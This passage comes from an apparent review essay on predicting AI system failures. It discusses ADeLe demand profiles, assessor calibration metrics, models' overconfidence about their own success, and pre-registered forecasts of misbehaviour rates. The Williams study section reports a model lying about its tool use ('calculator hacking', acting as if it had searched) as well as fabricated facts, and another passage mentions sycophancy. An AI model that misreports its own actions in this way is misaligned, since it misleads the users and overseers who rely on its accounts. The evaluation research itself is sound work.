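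A forest can also learn patterns that contradict the idea of a profile. A profile implies that a higher demand never helps, but if a system did better at level 4 of some scale than at level 3, the forest could learn to predict more success at level 4. Zhou and colleagues also tried logistic regression, in which each demand can only steadily raise or lower the odds of success. It reached an AUROC of 0.80, so most of the forest's predictive power does not depend on such irregular patterns.

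Other assessors don't use demand ratings. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained a second forest on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. They averaged the embeddings of all the words in a question, which preserves its topic but loses the word order. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, to read the full question and predict whether a given system would answer correctly. The fine-tuning took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. On familiar kinds of questions, the fine-tuned model did as well as the forest with demand ratings, and the forest with word embeddings did somewhat worse.

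Such text-based assessors can be useful even though nobody can interpret how they reach their predictions. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a small language model, trained in a similar way, screened out nearly half of a larger model's failures before the larger model ran. But a text-based assessor may be relying on the style of a particular benchmark. This is less likely with an assessor that uses the ratings, because they leave out the wording.

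### Inferring abilities and predicting with them

Researchers can also specify in advance how abilities and demands interact, then infer which abilities best explain a system's results. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) did this for agents in a simulated 3D arena in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. Several of them later worked on ADeLe.

A measurement layout is a model of a test that specifies which features of a task challenge which abilities, and how the chances of meeting each challenge combine. When one ability can't make up for another, the layout multiplies these chances. For example, an agent that can't see the reward gains nothing from being good at navigation, so its chance of success is roughly its chance of seeing the reward times its chance of reaching it. The method starts with a wide range of possible levels for each ability and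 narrows it as results come in. If an agent fails when the reward is far away but succeeds when it is small and near, the likely cause is poor navigation.

Each ability estimate has a margin of uncertainty, which the ADeLe formula does not account for. Burden and colleagues profiled 68 agents from a competition using 69 tasks. One agent, which succeeded on 54% of the tasks, had an estimated navigation ability of 2.50 ± 1.08 on a scale that ended at 5.3. To test the predictions, Burden and colleagues held back a random fifth of the tasks and repeated this 15 times. For agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, the predictions were better than using the agent's average.

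Their second experiment is more revealing because the right answer was known. One team invented 30 artificial agents with specified strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results on tests of object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. Another team, which had not seen the specifications, tried to work them out from the results. It described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did not spot the "fraudsters", which used tricks such as going to the place where the reward was last visible. It also misjudged an agent that was good at object permanence only in tasks with cups, because the layout did not take the type of task into account.

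This check can't be run on a real language model's profile because the model's true abilities are unknown. The experiment is a warning that a profile can fit a system's results and still be wrong about what produced them. The typical error for object permanence was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout. The method's practical drawback is that an expert has to design a layout for each domain, whereas the ADeLe rubrics apply to any text question.

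### Asking the system

A language model can also estimate its own chance of success, which requires no rubrics and no record of past results. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would not, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family.

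In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for a solved task and cost $1 for a failed one. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates of its chances of success after seeing itself fail, and its profit stayed around zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline about half of the contracts and made money, but it became more cautious in general and no better at choosing which contracts to accept. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so the problem was in the estimates.

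The same weakness appears on longer tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the leading models at the time, on 100 software tasks that require changes to several files. Before work began, a second copy of each model read the task and the existing code and estimated the chance of success. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, but it succeeded on only 22% of the tasks. The AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini. These numbers are uncertain because there were only 100 tasks, and the interval for GPT runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

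All three AUROC values were slightly lower after the estimator saw the finished code, perhaps because plausible-looking code raises its confidence. In one case, its estimate rose from 45% to 82% after it saw an incorrect solution.

Overconfidence alone would be easy to correct. Kaddour and colleagues found that a standard rescaling cut the average calibration error of GPT's confidence estimates for finished work from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, so it can't separate the tasks a model fails from those it solves if the model is about as confident on both.

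The problem persists in later models. In *Blind Spots* (October 2026), a study of tasks in a command-line terminal, every model overestimated its success before starting. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident, overestimated by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41 points.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates predicting which tasks are harder from predicting which attempts at the same task will fail, which such studies usually mix. Small, untrained agents attempted each household task several times in a text-based simulation. Their confidence in the first few steps distinguished easier tasks from harder ones well, with an AUROC of about 0.83. But their confidence before the first step was no better than chance at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. A demand profile can't distinguish these attempts either,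 because its ratings are the same for every attempt.

Even when a model predicts its own behaviour correctly, it may not be drawing on any knowledge of itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, mostly of tendencies such as giving in to a user's pushback. When the models saw only a description of the situation, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. Asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, with a correlation of 0.28.

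One of the nine evaluations measured capability. In that evaluation, a model's predictions from the exact questions correlated at 0.43 with its actual success rates across subjects, while the average results of the other models correlated at 0.83. The models mostly did worse on the same subjects, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to the individual model.

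An ability profile may also predict a system's failures partly by identifying questions that are hard for all systems. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, then trained a random forest for each system on that rating alone. The average AUROC was 0.73. Using the 19 ratings raises it to 0.84, which is a substantial gain, but the single crude rating already provides more than half of the improvement over chance (0.5).

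It is less clear how a system's own confidence compares with a demand-based assessor on the same questions. The AUROC values above come from different tasks, and successes are easier to separate from failures when the tasks range from simple date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics than when they are all demanding software repairs. The best hint is an older result that Zhou and colleagues cite in their survey of the field. Schellaert and colleagues built an assessor for more than 100 language tasks, and it predicted success better than the models' own confidence did.

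### Asking people

Most users rely on their own judgement of what a system can do. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical economics paper, explains why this is difficult to judge. Errors are local, so a system can be very good at one task and poor at another that looks similar, and small changes in phrasing or formatting can alter the result.

Zhou and colleagues review experiments in which people judged models' performance poorly. In an online forecasting game by Nicholas Carlini, people were only marginally better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would answer correctly. Vafa and colleagues found that people who had seen a model's earlier answers tended to overestimate how well it would do next, particularly with larger models and when the stakes were high. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations from a model made users more confident in its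 answer, whether or not it was right.

People may be better at judging tasks than at judging AI systems. *SciPredict* (2026) had language models predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences and had human experts rate the difficulty and feasibility of each prediction. The models were more accurate on questions the experts considered easier and more feasible. The models' own ratings predicted their accuracy less well. The experts were not forecasting any model's performance, so the result supports the idea behind the rubrics, which is to rate a task without considering the system that will attempt it.

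In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants wrote standing instructions for a chatbot and predicted which character traits it would show. Their predictions were in the right direction, but they overestimated the desirable traits and underestimated sycophancy. Predicting traits differs from predicting success on a task, though Vafa found similar optimism. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an ability profile may help people make more reliable predictions. An experiment could test this by giving some users the profile and others only the benchmark scores, then comparing their forecasts.

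### Does the shortfall cause the failure?

Microsoft presents ADeLe as a way to both predict and explain performance, and in the preprint Zhou and colleagues call the explanation "causal". In the toy case, they say, the system fails because its second ability is insufficient, and one can ask what would happen if that ability were higher or the demand lower. A profile can predict failures even if this causal claim is false, but a developer who uses the profile to fix them needs the claim to be true. A developer who believes that a system fails for lack of chemistry knowledge will train it on more chemistry, and that effort is wasted if the real obstacle is the length of the questions.

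The explanation holds only if the rating of 4 reflects something that makes the question hard. The ratings agree with human judgement, and success falls as they rise on nearly every scale. But demands tend to occur together, so it is difficult to tell which of them matters. Zhou and colleagues found that a forest with only six of the 19 values still reaches an AUROC of 0.81. Leaving out atypicality, volume and unguessability lowers the full forest's AUROC only to 0.83, yet a forest with just those three reaches 0.74. The values can evidently substitute for one another. This doesn't harm the forecasts, but it means we can't tell from accurate forecasts which demand caused a failure.

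The values that matter most to the forests' predictions also differ between model families. Logical reasoning ranks second for the Llama models but falls outside the top ten for the DeepSeek models. Spatio-physical reasoning ranks fifth for DeepSeek, even though success did not fall at higher levels of that scale when the researchers examined it separately. Perhaps it helps the forest distinguish certain types of question that are difficult for other reasons.

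The system must also have an ability that exists apart from the failures it is supposed to explain. An ability score summarizes past successes and failures at each demand level, so saying that a system fails hard chemistry questions because its chemistry ability is low comes close to saying that it fails them because it usually does. The statement has some content, since the score comes from other questions and could be wrong about this one, but it does not identify anything inside the system that produces the failure. Burden and colleagues' fraudsters show how results can make a system appear to have an ability it lacks.

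Even if both the demand and the ability are real, something else may have caused the failure. Zhou and colleagues limited most systems to answers of 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) but allowed 16,384 for models that reason in steps. If a system ran out of space during a long calculation, that would count as a failure and appear in its profile as a weakness in mathematics. An error by the automatic grader would have the same effect.

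The last premise is that changing the demand or the ability would change the outcome. The forecasts in the preprint concern existing systems and questions, and questions rated 4 for chemistry differ from those rated 2 in many other ways. A test of this premise would change one demand and hold the rest constant. For example, researchers could take questions that require advanced chemistry but little else, and write a second version of each that supplies the chemical fact needed to answer it. A third version would instead add an irrelevant fact of the same length, to rule out an effect of the extra text. Raters who don't know the study's purpose would check that only the chemistry demand had changed.

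If the causal account is right, the useful fact should help systems whose chemistry ability is below the original demand and make little difference to those well above it. The useless fact should help none of them. The experiment could also show how abilities combine. In the toy case, lowering the second demand from 4 to 1 raises the arithmetic mean from 0.67 to 0.82, the geometric mean from 0.52 to 0.82 and the minimum from 0.12 to 0.73. Lowering the third demand, which the system's ability already exceeds, should barely change any of the three.

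Researchers already know how to make such edits. Zhou and colleagues mention that Zhu and colleagues paraphrased problems or added context to them, which is much like raising the demands for verbal comprehension and attention. Changing one ability by itself is harder. A developer could train a system on chemistry texts and check whether it improves only on chemistry questions, but training rarely affects just one ability, and the texts might contain the answers.

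## When a predicted probability of failure can be trusted

A developer who only wants to avoid failures, not fix them, does not need a causal explanation but does need accurate probabilities. Predicted probabilities can be wrong in two ways, either of which can occur without the other. Discrimination is poor when the predictor fails to give lower chances of success to the questions the system will get wrong, and calibration is poor when its percentages do not match how often the system succeeds.

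### Ranking the questions and getting the percentages right

Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If you pick at random one question that the system answered correctly and one that it got wrong, AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave the correctly answered one a higher chance of success, with a tie counting as half.

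Suppose a system answers five questions. It gets three right, for which the predicted chances of success were 90%, 80% and 40%, and two wrong, for which they were 60% and 20%. Pairing each success with each failure gives six pairs. The success had the higher predicted chance in every pair except that of 40% and 60%, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Halving all five percentages would leave the AUROC at 0.83 because their order would be the same, but the predicted chances would be much too low.

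To check calibration, evaluators group questions with similar predictions and compare each group's average prediction with its actual success rate. A reliability diagram plots the first on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number:

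ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |*s*_b − *p*_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of questions in group *b*, *N* is the total number of questions, *s*_b is the share of the group's questions the system got right, and *p*_b is the group's average prediction. Zhou and colleagues use ten groups of equal width (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on). An ECE of 0.01 means the groups' average predictions are typically off by about one percentage point.

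GPT-4o answered 71.3% of the ADeLe questions correctly. A predictor that assigns every question a 71.3% chance of success has an ECE of 0, because all the questions fall into one group whose average prediction equals its success rate. Its AUROC is 0.5, because it ranks no question above another. It is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide which questions to give to GPT-4o.

In a milder case from the *Nature* supplement, Zhou and colleagues gave their random forest only atypicality, volume and unguessability. Its average ECE was 0.006, compared with 0.011 for the forest with all 19 values, but its AUROC was about 0.10 lower. Choosing between the two forests by ECE alone would therefore mean picking the less useful one.

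The Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, penalises both faults:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*_i − *v*_i)²

where *p*_i is the prediction for question *i*, and *v*_i is 1 if the system gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. When all predictions within a group are identical, the score splits exactly into two parts:

Brier = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) (*p*_b − *s*_b)² + Σ (*n*_b / *N*) *s*_b (1 − *s*_b)

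The first part measures calibration. The second, called refinement, is small when the groups' success rates are close to 0 or 1, which means the predictor has separated successes from failures. The constant predictor for GPT-4o scores 0 on the first part and 0.713 × 0.287 = 0.205 on the second.

Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) point out in *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for predictors of language model success, that the Brier score also depends on how often the system succeeds. Babbage-002, an old OpenAI model, got only 10.2% of the ADeLe questions right, so always predicting that average scores 0.092. That looks much better than the 0.205 for another model, although neither constant prediction separates the questions a model will get right from those it will get wrong. To compare predictors across systems, *PredictaBoard* uses a rescaled version called Winkler's score, which is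 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the system's average success rate, and negative for anything worse.

### Results on familiar kinds of questions

Zhou and colleagues tested their predictors on held-out questions from the same 63 tasks as the training questions. They applied the formula to the whole collection. The table shows averages over the 15 systems.

| Predictor | AUROC | ECE |
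|---|---|---|
| Random forest with demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.011 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.840 | 0.043 |
| Random forest with word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.032 |
| Formula, best version (*r* = 0.25) | 0.757 | 0.106 |
| System's average for every question | 0.500 | about 0 |

The averages give more weight to systems that answered more questions correctly, because Zhou and colleagues consider those systems more representative of present and future models. Success is also easier to predict for most of them. The unweighted average AUROC of the forest with demand ratings is 0.825.

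This forest and the fine-tuned model rank questions about equally well, but the forest is better calibrated for all 15 systems. For GPT-4o, the fine-tuned model gave 8,040 of the 16,108 questions a chance of success above 90% and 1,803 a chance below 10%. The forest put only 5,615 above 90% and 469 below 10%. Since the two rank questions about equally well, the fine-tuned model is probably overconfident at both ends. Overconfidence is often easy to correct, and the rescaling that Kaddour and colleagues applied to a model's confidence in its own work might close much of the gap. The forest's better calibration on familiar tasks is therefore not a strong reason to prefer demand ratings.

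Chance also contributes to the ECE, so even a perfectly calibrated predictor would show some error, just as 100 tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 50 heads. A rough calculation from the sizes of the ten groups for GPT-4o puts this error at about 0.007. The forest's measured ECE for GPT-4o is 0.014, so it is very well calibrated on familiar questions. For a test of 200 questions, the same calculation gives about 0.06, so a developer who measures an ECE of 0.06 on a test that small has not shown that the predictor is badly calibrated.

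The formula is much worse calibrated. Its average ECE of 0.106 means that when it predicts a 20% chance of failure, the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. The geometric mean (*r* = 0) has an average ECE of 0.206, and for OpenAI's o1 the error reaches 0.312. Of the three versions of the formula, the geometric mean is the best calibrated for the seven systems that got fewer than half of the questions right, and the worst for the eight that got more than half right. One would expect this if it underestimated every system's chance of success, because that error is smallest for systems that often fail. The formula's treatment of guessing probably contributes.

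The measured abilities may still be accurate. Zhou and colleagues never fitted the formula's output to actual success rates, and doing so might correct much of the error. But for now, the only predictor that works directly from an ability profile produces numbers that should not be read as probabilities.

### The "88% accuracy"

Microsoft reports 88% accuracy for "new tasks", which most readers will take to mean that 88% of the forecasts of success or failure are correct. *Predicting and explaining AI model performance*, Microsoft's earlier post about the preprint, also reports this figure.

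The preprint's result tables list AUROC and ECE but no such accuracy. The forest's AUROC is 0.882 for GPT-4o and 0.870 for Llama-3.1-405B. The "88%" is almost certainly GPT-4o's AUROC, the highest of the 15. It means that, given one question that GPT-4o got right and one that it got wrong, the forest ranks them correctly 88% of the time. This doesn't directly apply to a user with a single question, who has no second question to compare it with.

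The published reliability diagrams are enough to estimate the real accuracy if predictions above 50% count as forecasts of success and the rest as forecasts of failure. Because the forest is so well calibrated, GPT-4o should have succeeded on about 95% of the 5,615 questions in the top group, about 85% of the 3,608 in the next, and so on. Across all groups, the forecasts would be right for about 83% of the questions for GPT-4o and 81% for Llama-3.1-405B, compared with 71% and 68% for always forecasting success.

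Even a true accuracy of 88% would mean little unless compared with the accuracy of always forecasting the same outcome. Babbage-002, for example, fails so often that always forecasting failure is 90% accurate. The phrase "new tasks" also overstates the result, because the AUROC of 0.882 was measured on new questions from familiar tasks. The AUROC is lower for tasks missing from the training data.

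### Predictions close to certainty

Developers will often care most about uses where the predicted chance of failure is close to zero. The usual ECE is least informative about these predictions. The forest's top group, with predicted success rates from 90% to 100%, contains 35% of all questions for GPT-4o and 55% for o1. It combines questions with a predicted success rate of 91%, which implies one failure in 11 attempts, with questions at 99.9%, which implies one in 1,000.

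Suppose half of the questions in this group have a predicted success probability of 0.91 and the other half 0.999. The average prediction is 0.9545. If the system actually succeeds on 95.45% of the questions in each half, the group contributes nothing to the ECE. But on the questions with a prediction of 0.999, the system fails 4.55% of the time, about 45 times the predicted rate of 0.1%.

Narrower groups near the top, such as 90 to 99% and 99 to 99.9%, would reveal this error. But the ECE would still count differences in percentage points, so mistaking a failure rate of 1% for 0.1% would add no more to it than mistaking 50.9% for 50%. For rare but harmful failures, the ratio between the predicted and actual rates is more informative.

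Checking such predictions takes a lot of data. If a system's true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *f*)^*n*

With *f* = 0.001, this chance falls below 5% at *n* = 2,995. A developer therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 4,740. In general, *n* trials without a failure support a rate below roughly 3/*n* (the rule of three). Even a perfect score on all 16,108 ADeLe questions would show only that a system's failure rate on such questions is below about 0.02%.

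The 3,000 trials should also be questions that resemble the intended use, that the predictor did not train on, and to which it gave this very high chance of success. They should be varied, because 3,000 date calculations made from one template are closer to a single trial repeated many times than to 3,000 independent ones.

PredictaBoard pairs each language model with an assessor that can reject questions before the model sees them. It measures the largest share of a benchmark's questions that the assessor can accept while keeping the model's error rate on them below a chosen limit, such as 5%. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this share the predictably valid region. Because the model and assessor are judged together, a model that always fails has no valid region, even though its failures are perfectly predictable.

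One study tested 41 models, each with 12 simple assessors that used numerical representations of the question text to predict whether the model would answer correctly. On held-out questions from MMLU-Pro, most assessors were close to chance and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. The best pairs of model and assessor still did well when one error in five was acceptable, which is not surprising given that the strongest model got 75% of all questions right. When the limit was 10%, the share of questions that could be accepted while keeping errors within the limit was much smaller, and for limits below 5% it was close to zero for every assessor.

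These assessors did not use demand ratings, and questions from one benchmark are harder to tell apart than questions from 20, so the forest might well do better. Zhou and colleagues' diagrams allow a rough estimate of its performance. If GPT-4o succeeds on about 95% of the top group, a user who gave it only those questions would avoid most of its roughly 4,600 failures but still see about 280.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also use the known outcomes to determine the region, by finding the lowest cut-off that would have kept errors below the limit. A developer has to set the cut-off in advance, which requires either calibrated probabilities near the top of the range or a separate set of graded answers for choosing it.

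### Calibration for each type of task

A predictor can be well calibrated overall and still make large errors that cancel out. For example, a predictor might give an 80% chance of success to each of 1,000 chemistry questions and 1,000 legal questions, when the system answers 95% of the chemistry questions and 65% of the legal questions correctly. The overall success rate is 80%, so the reliability diagram looks perfect. But a law firm relying on the prediction would see 35% of its questions fail instead of the predicted 20%.

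Zhou and colleagues' reliability diagrams show each system separately but pool all 63 tasks. Some tasks are too small to check separately. One has only 14 questions on medical diagnosis scores, and another has 22 logic puzzles of one type. If a system gets seven of 14 questions right, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 23% to 77%, which fits almost any prediction. With 400 questions and a success rate of 80%, the interval is about four percentage points either way. To check predictions for a particular use, a developer would need a few hundred new questions of that kind, and thousands more if almost no failures are acceptable.

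Medical researchers have faced similar questions for longer. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, illustrate their advice with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They consider it essential to report AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness, and a plot of the predicted probabilities separated by outcome. For AI systems, that last plot would show how many failures had received a high predicted chance of success. Zhou and colleagues report the first two of these four.

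### Errors in the grading

Researchers use graded answers both to train a predictor and to test it. Zhou and colleagues checked 100 of the automatic grades by hand and found 98 correct. With a sample this small, the grader's true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

An error rate of 2% hardly matters for a system that fails on 30% of questions, but it makes very low failure rates impossible to measure. Let *a* be the share of correct answers that the grader wrongly rejects and *m* the share of wrong answers that it misses. The failure rate that the evaluator observes is then

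observed rate = *f* (1 − *m*) + (1 − *f*) *a*

Suppose the true failure rate *f* is 0.1%, and the grader marks 2% of successes as failures (*a*) and 2% of failures as successes (*m*). The observed failure rate is then about 2.1%, or 21 times the true rate. An evaluator who knew *a* and *m* exactly could calculate *f* from the observed rate. In practice, even a small uncertainty about *a* is larger than *f*, so people would have to recheck every apparent failure and a sample of the apparent successes.

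Zhou and colleagues argue in the supplement that errors by the grader and by the model that rates the demands make their predictors look worse than they are. This is reasonable for random errors, which no predictor could anticipate, but systematic errors are more worrying. If the grader regularly accepts a certain kind of plausible but wrong medical answer, the forest will learn to predict success on those questions, and its predictions will look right because the same grader scores the answers. The ECE would be excellent, but it would measure how well the forest predicts the grader's approval.

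Zhou and colleagues dropped questions on which their two graders did not clearly agree. Real users also ask questions like these, and the published calibration figures don't cover them.

### Forecasts on record before the results

Zhou and colleagues predicted answers that already existed. Cross-validation excludes each answer from the training data of the forest that predicts it, but researchers can still see the answers and may choose a method partly because it gives good results. Recording the predictions before anyone has seen the outcomes prevents this.

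*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts made for a new model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with what happened after its release. The ADeLe experiments did not attempt a comparison of this kind. The forecasts covered how often the model would misbehave in 20 ways, such as producing hateful content or lying about its use of tools. These are overall rates, so the study does not test whether anyone can predict which particular questions a model will get wrong.

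The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies was the forecast. The researchers later graded real conversations from the second and third weeks after release in the same way.

The researchers registered their forecasts and statistical tests on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

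To score the forecasts, they used a penalty based on logarithms. If the graders find a misbehaviour *K* times in *N* replies, a forecast rate of *p* receives the penalty

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

The logarithmic scoring rule suits rare events much better than the Brier score does. The study's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Compared with a perfect forecast, this error raises the Brier score by only 0.03% but the logarithmic penalty by about 23%.

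Most forecasts were much closer. The average error was a factor of 1.75 across GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases that the researchers analysed in retrospect. They compared the simulation with a standard test that uses prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, the rate of some type of prohibited content changed by at least half. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the standard test did so in seven.

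For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did not clearly beat the simple forecast that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. It did better in the 11 categories where behaviour had changed noticeably, and was closer in eight of them. An ability-based predictor should be compared with the same kind of forecast, since many of a new model's successes and failures will be the same as its predecessor's.

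Registration also made mistakes visible. After seeing the results, Williams and colleagues discovered that they had entered the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The error had made the simple forecast look worse than it was. Correcting it turned a small average advantage for the simulation into a small disadvantage. They published the results before and after the correction and do not treat the corrected comparisons as confirming their hypotheses.

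The study traced its largest errors mostly to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved. Without these differences, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The study has the same grading weakness as ADeLe, because one grader judged the replies both before and after release. A consistent grading error would affect both rates, so they could agree even though both were wrong.

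Outside evaluators cannot repeat the study because they have no access to OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used a random sample of about 100,000 public conversations that users had agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. For five OpenAI models, 95% of the resulting forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the rates in real use. This is good enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 could mean anything from about one to 110. Errors were much larger for misbehaviour linked to longer tasks with tools, which the old conversations rarely contain.

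The rule of three limits these methods too. Sheahan and Carroll note that a failure has to occur in about three of every 100,000 replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in their sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for this. That would help only if the evaluators knew which conversations were risky.

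Comparing forecasts with results after release also requires someone to notice the failures. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 publicly documented failures of deployed systems and judged 53% of them to be silent, meaning that they were found only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later. Incidents that reach courts and newspapers are not a random sample, so this percentage is not a reliable estimate for failures in general. But a developer who counts only reported failures will record the silent ones as successes, and a predictor that underestimates the risk of failure will then look well calibrated. To avoid this, evaluators have to grade a random sample of the system's answers after release, including those that nobody complained about.

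## Predicting failure on tasks unlike those tested

ADeLe's best results come from questions of the same kinds as those the predictor was trained on. Developers usually need forecasts for less familiar tasks. These may be new tasks from a benchmark whose other tasks the predictor was trained on, such as another subject from a large exam collection. They may also come from a new benchmark with its own format and mix of demands, or from real work, which wasn't designed as a test and may have no single right answer. Zhou and colleagues tested predictions on new tasks and new benchmarks, but not on real work.

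### Withheld tasks and benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues trained their assessors without certain tasks or benchmarks, then predicted results on the omitted ones. Each table cell gives the AUROC (how well predictions separate successes from failures) followed by the ECE (the average gap between predicted and observed success rates). As before, the averages over the 15 systems give more weight to the stronger ones.

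| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with demand ratings | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.747 / 0.037 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.840 / 0.043 | 0.788 / 0.075 | 0.692 / 0.121 |
| Random forest with word embeddings | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.480 / 0.114 |

The random forest that uses demand ratings predicts almost as well on new tasks as on familiar ones. It does less well on new benchmarks, where its predictions are off by about four percentage points on average. The fine-tuned model ranks familiar questions as well as the forest does, but its predictions are off by about 12 points on new benchmarks. This is probably because it learned much about the style and topics of particular benchmarks, which doesn't help on others.

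The forest with word embeddings does slightly worse than chance on new benchmarks, and for GPT-4o its AUROC is only 0.40. This may be partly an artefact of the test. Leaving out a hard benchmark raises the average success rate in the remaining training data, so a predictor that relies on that average will overestimate success on the hard benchmark. It will similarly underestimate success on an easy benchmark that is left out. If researchers calculate AUROC over several benchmarks together, such a predictor can score below 0.5 even though it has learned nothing misleading about the questions.

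The averages hide a large difference between systems. The preprint by Zhou and colleagues gives these AUROC values for the forest with demand ratings:

| System | Reasons in steps by default | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.882 | 0.852 | 0.826 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | No | 0.870 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | Yes | 0.860 | 0.837 | 0.728 |
| OpenAI o1 | Yes | 0.853 | 0.811 | 0.710 |
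| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | Yes | 0.841 | 0.812 | 0.703 |

On familiar and new tasks, the results are similar whether or not a system reasons in steps. On new benchmarks, the forest predicts the reasoning models much less well and loses most of its lead over the fine-tuned model. Its unweighted average lead in AUROC there is about 0.02 for the six reasoning models, compared with about 0.08 for the nine other systems. For o1, the two assessors score 0.710 and 0.704. Today's leading models reason in steps, so o1 is probably a better guide than GPT-4o to how the method would do on them.

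### Does the training data cover too few combinations of demands?

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline on new benchmarks mainly to gaps in the training data. Their 63 tasks miss many combinations of demands, and some benchmarks, such as the chemistry collection ChemLLMBench, barely overlap with the others in their demands. When researchers withhold such a benchmark, the forest has to extrapolate. Zhou and colleagues suggest that predictions for any new task or benchmark could be as good as for familiar ones if the training questions covered the possible combinations efficiently.

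Two other results from Zhou and colleagues fit this explanation. When they made ADeLe-Light, the shorter version of the test, about two-thirds of the questions had demand profiles close enough to their neighbours' to count as redundant, so the full collection is less varied than its size suggests. They also trained a single forest on the answers of all 15 systems. This gave it 15 times as many answers to learn from but no new questions, and its AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.735, slightly lower than with one forest per system.

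The paper attributes the fact that predictions worsen most for the reasoning models to a shortage of very hard questions. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the collection correctly, and the best systems still often succeed at level 5, so the forest has few failures to learn from. But the shortage is the same on familiar tasks, where the forest predicts o1 well. It can explain the drop only if o1's failures are concentrated in a few benchmarks, so that withholding one of them removes much of the evidence about how o1 fails. Counting o1's failures by benchmark would show whether they are concentrated in this way.

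The coverage explanation assumes that P(success | demand profile), the chance of success given the demands, is the same in every benchmark. This may be false, because two questions with identical ratings can differ in difficulty for a reason that no scale captures. ChemLLMBench includes tasks such as proposing new molecules and predicting the products of a reaction, and GPT-4o got only 27% of its questions right. If GPT-4o struggles partly because of the notation for molecules, adding questions with similar ratings from other fields would not help, because the same ratings would still mean a different chance of success in ChemLLMBench.

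Researchers could begin to test whether thin coverage is the problem with the existing data. For each question in a withheld benchmark, they could measure how close its demand profile is to those of the nearest training questions. If thin coverage is the problem, predictions should be good for questions with close neighbours and poor for isolated ones. If predictions are poor even for questions with close neighbours, the scales are missing something that affects performance.

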